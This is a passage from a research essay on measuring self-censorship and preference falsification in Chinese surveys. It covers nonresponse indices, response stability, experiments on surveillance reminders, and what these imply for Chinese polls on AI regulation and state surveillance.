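The 2020 team suggests that the quick reactions could instead reflect internalised fear, because people who have lived with repression for years may have learned to link the government with approved words automatically. The test also runs on a computer, so respondents who worry about online surveillance may feel pressure to perform well on it. This objection is hard to rule out, but if the same fear produced both the quick reactions and the false answers, people with high implicit trust should also have claimed more trust when asked, and they did not. Noise in the test could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

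The same survey contains evidence that some respondents overstate their trust in the government. On a 100-point scale, the highest self-monitors expressed about 10 points more trust than the lowest, but their implicit trust was no higher.

### Respondents who say "don't know"

A critic who is reluctant to lie can simply decline to answer. Shen and Truex used this kind of silence to compare countries in the World Values Survey. Their self-censorship index is:

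Index = average nonresponse on regime questions − average nonresponse on harmless questions

The index is the average share of people who skip questions about the regime minus the average share who skip harmless ones. The regime questions cover confidence in the government, how democratic the country is and how well it respects human rights. The harmless ones cover life satisfaction, confidence in television and whether most people can be trusted. The subtraction is meant to account for people who skip questions because they are bored or have no opinion. If an average of 14 per cent skip the regime questions and 4 per cent skip the others, the index is 10 points.

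The average was 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 points in full democracies, a small difference. In places such as Singapore and Thailand, people answered regime questions about as readily as people in democracies did. Shen and Truex infer that these questions may not be very sensitive in most authoritarian countries, and that fewer people may be faking support than Kuran's theory would suggest. The harshest dictatorships are missing from the data, though, because they do not allow such surveys.

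China is an exception, with scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012 among the highest of any authoritarian country in the study. Truex estimates that roughly 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes towards the regime. Correcting for silence on that scale would lower the usual support figures but still leave a large majority. Suppose that 10 per cent of a sample stay silent because they oppose the government, and 90 per cent of the rest say they support it. If everyone who answered was honest, support in the whole sample would be 81 per cent.

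Shen and Truex found more nonresponse among women, older people, people outside the Party and those with less education or a rural household registration. Ratigan and Rabin, who studied four Chinese surveys, also found that rural and less educated people were more likely to skip sensitive questions. Li and colleagues note that in other studies these are often not the people who falsify most. They suggest that some villagers may say "don't know" because they do not understand a question about democracy or human rights, while better-educated city dwellers understand it and give a false answer. Questions about life satisfaction are easier, so subtracting the nonresponse to them would not fully correct for this. Some of Truex's 10 per cent may therefore not be hiding their views.

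### When fear reduces silence

In *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, Shamaileh (2024) makes the more basic objection that frightened people may avoid saying "don't know". Everyone knows the answer the government wants, and its real supporters have no reason to withhold it, so "don't know" looks like mild criticism. A critic who might say "don't know" out of mild fear will praise the government if the fear is stronger.

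Shamaileh's model puts answers on a scale from 1 (the harshest criticism) to 5 (full support), with "don't know" at 3. The respondent weighs the cost of departing from the government's preferred answer, d, against the discomfort of departing from their own true view, t. The size of that discomfort is c. The best compromise is:

Answer = (5d + ct) / (d + c)

The respondent picks the available answer closest to this number. For a committed critic with t = 1 and c = 0.5, the formula gives 1.7 when d is 0.1, so the critic offers mild criticism. At d = 0.5 it gives 3, and the critic says "don't know". At d = 0.9 it gives 3.6, and the critic expresses mild support. Nonresponse therefore rises and then falls as repression increases, while the answers move steadily further from the critic's true opinion.

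Shamaileh simulated 1,000 democracies and 1,000 autocracies whose citizens had identical private opinions and differed only in how much they stood to lose by dissenting. The average self-censorship index was 2.9 points in the autocracies and 2.5 in the democracies, even though people in many of the autocracies were heavily falsifying their opinions. The real data look much the same, so the low scores that Shen and Truex found in most authoritarian countries are weak evidence of honesty.

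The model depends on silence being risky. Shamaileh accepts that if a government punishes only active dissent, nonresponse could be a reasonable measure of falsification. Nobody has shown which assumption fits Chinese respondents better. Either way, China's high score is a warning sign, and concealment could exceed the 10 per cent estimate. The youngest Chinese respondents, born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, skipped sensitive questions about as rarely as people in Western democracies. They may be less afraid than their elders or more practised at giving the expected answer.

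### Stable answers

If Chinese respondents were answering at random or guessing what the interviewer wanted, their answers should change a good deal from one survey to the next. In *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, Pan and Xu (2025) asked the same people about policy more than once. One sample was 891 urban adults surveyed in January 2019, 55 per cent of whom took the survey again a month later. Another was 992 first-year Chinese university students, 615 in China and the rest in the United States. About 80 per cent of the students answered again a year later, in September 2020.

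Pan and Xu combined several questions on each subject into a single score and calculated the correlation between the two rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Among the urban adults, the correlation was about 0.75 for political liberalism, the market economy, nationalism and traditional values. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.67 among the students, who answered fewer questions and lived through the start of the pandemic between rounds. Pan and Xu consider these correlations comparable to those in American data, although the American surveys were further apart in time.

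These results count against the idea that Chinese respondents have no real opinions or that they all recite the same official answer. If everyone gave the approved answer, there would be no lasting differences between people's answers. But a correlation measures only whether people keep their relative positions. If each critic shifted their answer one point towards the official position in both January and February, the correlation would be just as high as if they had all been honest.

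Better-educated people gave the most stable answers on political liberalism and the market economy, but in several studies that looked for concealment, they also concealed the most. Pan and Xu do not treat stability as proof of sincerity. They left out politically sensitive questions to reduce falsification, and they think stable private views, combined with strong pressure to conform, probably lead many people in China to falsify their preferences.

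## What does this imply for Chinese polls on AI regulation and state surveillance?

International polls regularly find that people in China are among the most enthusiastic about AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 30 countries about AI in 2025 and also supplied figures for China, which appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country said AI products made them nervous. In China, 78 per cent expected AI to save them time, compared with a global average of 56 per cent. In its next survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI.

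The most detailed recent evidence on regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the survey firm Dynata asked roughly 2,000 adults in each of seven countries, including 2,036 in China, how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents then chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, a method called a conjoint experiment. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either the government or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. Chinese respondents preferred government to firms and national to international rules. They leaned only slightly towards safety, which could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely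 to choose a proposal that put safety first.

Sensitivity bias requires four conditions: respondents imagine a listener, think the listener could learn their answer, think the listener prefers a certain answer, and expect a penalty for not giving it. The first two depend mostly on how a survey is run, while the other two vary from question to question. A single Chinese poll on AI can therefore contain some questions with a large bias and others with almost none.

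### Which answers does the state prefer?

Respondents can easily guess the approved answer to a question about AI's benefits, because Chinese officials have spent decades urging people to seize the opportunities of new technology. But someone who says that AI makes them nervous is criticising a product and has little to fear. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of Chinese respondents said that they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share in any Asia-Pacific market that the company reported on.

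A bigger problem is that enthusiasm for AI can mean several things. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* (2026), a magazine essay, traces Chinese attitudes to AI back to the mass layoffs of the late 1990s, when more than 24 million state-sector workers lost their jobs while others grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says the period left people with a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. Someone who feels this way may call AI beneficial because they are afraid to ignore it. The essay's evidence is historical, so it doesn't show how many respondents think like this. But their answers would be sincere, so a list experiment would not change them. Pollsters would need to ask separately whether people like AI and whether they feel they have a choice about using it.

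Questions about AI's risks often have no obviously loyal answer. In a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm, 76.3 per cent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). If people will tell a state broadcaster this, the worry itself can't be very dangerous to admit.

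Self-censorship may affect whom respondents say they are worried about more than how worried they say they are. Complaining that an app sells personal data is safe, while complaining that the police read private messages may not be. A respondent who fears both might mention only the first, and the poll would then measure the amount of worry fairly well but misidentify its cause. Respondents who see AI as a national project may also play down its risks, while those who have heard officials stress the need for control may exaggerate them.

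In China, regulating AI means giving the state more control over it, so supporting regulation is the safe answer and a critic of the state might hide their objections. But high support is poor evidence of fear, because Britons and Americans gave similar answers. The same is true of high support among students at elite Chinese universities. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), 85.3 per cent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and only 6 per cent disagreed. The write-up compares this with two American polls. In November 2022, 82 per cent of adults supported government regulation of AI, but two months later only 55 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate it. Much of that 27-point difference probably comes from the wording, which can evidently matter more than the average sensitivity bias in authoritarian countries.

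The conjoint experiment partly hides why respondents choose a proposal, which gives critics some protection. Someone who picks safety rules run by firms could say they chose the proposal for the safety, but this explanation doesn't work when two proposals differ in only one feature. The Chinese results largely fit official policy. Beijing wants both rapid innovation and state control of risks, so neither safety nor innovation is clearly the loyal choice, and respondents were almost evenly divided. They had clearer preferences on government authority, where the official position is also clearer.

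Fear could explain Chinese respondents' preference for national rules over international ones, but so could agreement with the government or years of hearing its arguments. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another explanation, that people in leading AI powers see less need for international rules. American respondents had no clear preference between the two. Across the seven countries, trust in government did not predict support for regulation, so answers to the regulation question probably reflect more than loyalty to the government, although the relationship could be different in China.

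Asking people whether they trust their own government to regulate AI is much closer to asking whether they support the regime. Ipsos asked this in 2025, and the share who said yes ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 81 per cent in Singapore, with an average of 54 per cent. The list in Stanford's report has no figure for China, although Ipsos supplied Chinese answers to other questions. If China is missing from the more sensitive comparisons, the rest will give a lopsided picture of Chinese opinion.

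Approval of state surveillance plausibly meets all four conditions. The state wants people to accept surveillance, objecting to it could look like having something to hide, and the question reminds respondents that somebody may be watching. Yet stated approval is well below stated trust in the central government. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) reports that 60.6 per cent of Chinese respondents said the government should definitely or probably have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged online, compared with 31.6 per cent in Kazakhstan. Nearly four in ten Chinese respondents did not endorse the practice, so many people are willing to withhold approval even on this question.

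### Ignorance or fear?

Surveys published since 2019 have found substantial support for China's Social Credit System, a collection of schemes that record and rate the conduct of people and companies. In a later experiment, published in 2022, Xu and two co-authors told some participants in three Chinese regions that the state could use the system for repression. These participants supported it significantly less.

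It would be a mistake to treat that drop as the amount of feigned support. The information gave people a new reason to dislike the system but also a new reason to keep quiet about it. If most of the earlier support had come from fear, a reminder of repression should have left it unchanged or increased it. Some people had probably approved sincerely because they knew only the official account, and were then willing to say that they had changed their minds. (Others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.)

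Suppose that 80 per cent of a sample say they approve of a surveillance programme, 60 per cent sincerely and 20 per cent out of fear. Researchers then describe how the police use it, and a quarter of the sincere supporters turn against it and say so. Stated approval falls to 65 per cent. The 15-point drop measures the effect of the information, but the remaining 65 per cent still includes the 20 per cent who were pretending. A list experiment could estimate their share. If the method worked perfectly, it would put approval at 60 per cent before the information and 45 per cent after it. No list experiment on AI or state surveillance in China appears to have been published.

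The closest substitute is an online experiment from June and July 2023, in which 4,507 people in mainland China read a story about a fictional character named Xiao Zhang. One of the nine versions mentioned no digital control, while the others added surveillance, censorship or both, aimed either at everyone or at Xiao Zhang personally. Participants then said how much they understood, accepted, supported and were satisfied with these practices, first as if they were Xiao Zhang and then in their own lives.

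The stories about surveillance and censorship made people more negative about Xiao Zhang's situation, but most of the changes in their views of real government policy were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers suggest that respondents either hid their opinions of the real policies or had found ways to rationalise those policies. Alternatively, respondents may have disliked what happened to Xiao Zhang but had no reason to change their views of real policy, because a story about an invented person contains no new facts about what the government does.

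The researchers also found that attitudes to real practices were on average 4.9 per cent more positive than attitudes to the fictional ones, which they interpret as moderate self-censorship. This figure is hard to use to correct poll results. In eight of the nine versions, participants were comparing their own lives with a story about surveillance or censorship, so anyone who thought real life was milder would honestly have rated it more positively. A very cautious respondent would also have guarded both answers and shown no difference.

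The experiment shows most clearly that people feel differently about different kinds of surveillance. Reading about monitoring through Xiao Zhang's own devices reduced positive emotions, such as happiness and security, nearly twice as much as reading about cameras that watched everyone. The team also held 50 interviews in ten cities in the spring of 2023, and many interviewees had barely noticed the cameras in public places. One thought that "only criminals will mind", but another was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitored private conversations. A poll about street cameras and a poll about private messages could therefore find very different levels of approval even if everyone answered honestly.

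Karpa's own experiment comes closer to measuring fear. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan took an online survey. Before the sensitive questions, one group read that the government could access information about their online activity, another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a control group read only standard instructions. All three groups were asked whether it was justified to join protests for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine. They were also asked a fourth, non-sensitive question about working more than 50 hours a week.

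In the control group, about 31 per cent chose "prefer not to answer" on the sensitive questions. The reminder of surveillance raised this share by 3.3 points and had no effect on the harmless question. Most of the increase came from the question about protests. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. This resembles the finding from Shanghai that better-informed people adjusted their answers most after the 2006 purge.

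The 3.3 points measure only the extra caution that the reminder caused. Total self-censorship could be much larger, because respondents who already assumed that the state was watching had less reason to react, and the experiment did not measure how many people gave false answers instead of refusing. The promise of encryption made no measurable difference, perhaps because respondents didn't believe it. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise was weaker than the reminder. Pollsters in China should not expect a line about confidentiality to eliminate self-censorship.

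### Why a standard correction does not work

A rough way to adjust Chinese answers about AI is to subtract the average gap for authoritarian governments, which is 14 points. If 80 per cent of respondents in China and 50 per cent in another country said they trust their government to regulate AI, this would leave 66 per cent for China. Half of the true gaps should fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points, and subtracting those figures would leave about 56 to 76 per cent. China would fall behind the other country only if the bias exceeded 30 points.

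This is a reasonable way to test how much bias the comparison can survive, but it does not estimate Chinese opinion. For one thing, it assumes that the bias is the same number of points on every question. Suppose that 90 per cent say they support the central government and 76 per cent really do. Then 14 of the 24 per cent who don't support it are lying, or about 58 per cent of them. If the same proportion of people who distrust the government on AI also lie, the true figure behind the stated 80 per cent is 52 per cent, because

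52 + 0.58 × 48 ≈ 80

The evidence about regime support thus implies a correction of 14 or 28 points, depending on whether one assumes the same gap or the same proportion of critics who lie. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Critics may well be more honest about AI than about the Party, in which case both corrections are too large.

Many respondents will also have no firm opinion about AI regulation, so they have nothing to conceal. Some may answer based on how they feel about the government in general, or how they think they ought to feel. Artificial deflation may also have made the 14-point average too high. Respondents in the country China is being compared with may also misreport their views, for instance because distrusting politicians is fashionable there.

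### Who takes these surveys?

Even honest answers can mislead if the respondents don't represent the population. Truex describes the 2000s as probably the golden age of survey research in China. Chinese and foreign universities collaborated on large face-to-face surveys, and new sampling methods based on satellite positioning helped them reach people missing from official lists. These surveys were expensive and needed the government's cooperation. Over the past ten years they have become harder to organise, and researchers have increasingly turned to online panels.

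Those panels lean towards urban, young and educated people and often include too many Party members. Some panelists take surveys for a living and rush through them, and bots are a growing problem. The 2023 experiment on digital control recruited people largely through advertisements and pop-ups in apps, and its quality checks removed 2,424 responses. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but not to groups that are absent. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. This is a serious gap in any estimate of support for state surveillance, because the authorities police both groups heavily.

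Dynata's sample for Lundgren and Tallberg had quotas for age, gender and education. These stop the sample from being too young or too educated, but villagers who join an online panel may still differ from those who don't. People who answer surveys on their phones probably also use AI more than people who rarely go online, which would make the country look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. On regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did, and a stronger preference for government over firms. A Chinese panel with too many such people will make the public look closer to the government's position even if no respondent is afraid to answer honestly.

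Sampling errors can also be confused with falsification. Several studies found that better-off Chinese people conceal the most, so a correction based on an online panel could be too large for the whole population. Some polls avoid these problems by leaving China out. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that in June 2026 the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI, but did not poll in China. Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries considered China the leader.

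### Surveys of Chinese AI experts

A survey of AI researchers can avoid some of these sampling problems by starting from a list of conference authors or laboratory staff. But such surveys are usually small, which makes hidden opinions very difficult to measure. With the same variances as in the earlier example and a true share of 50 per cent, a list experiment with 200 experts has a standard error of

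√(3.35 / 199) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points. An estimate of 50 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 25 to 75. The bias in the direct answers would have to be around 36 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Giving every expert two lists would reduce the standard error to about 9 points, which is still too large to detect anything but massive concealment.

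Experts are also easier to identify. If a survey records someone's employer, seniority and research field, only one person in the country may fit the description, even without a name. A list experiment hides the expert's answer to one sensitive question, but their direct answers to the other questions are still recorded alongside those details. Many Chinese researchers work for public universities or depend on state grants, so, like the public-sector employees in the Shanghai study, they may have more to lose than other people.

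Self-censorship probably affects some questions more than others. An expert has little political reason to lie about how soon AI will be able to do a certain task, though they may want to please an employer or a funder. Saying whether the government's AI rules are adequate is much riskier. In the student survey, respondents ranked the use of AI for surveillance as their greatest concern, which suggests that a general question about risks can produce candid answers even from people with promising careers ahead of them. Researchers who want candour from experts could ask about dangers separately from the government's performance, and collect only broad categories for age and workplace. Broad categories would make it harder to compare laboratories or disciplines, but with 200 respondents those comparisons would be unreliable anyway.
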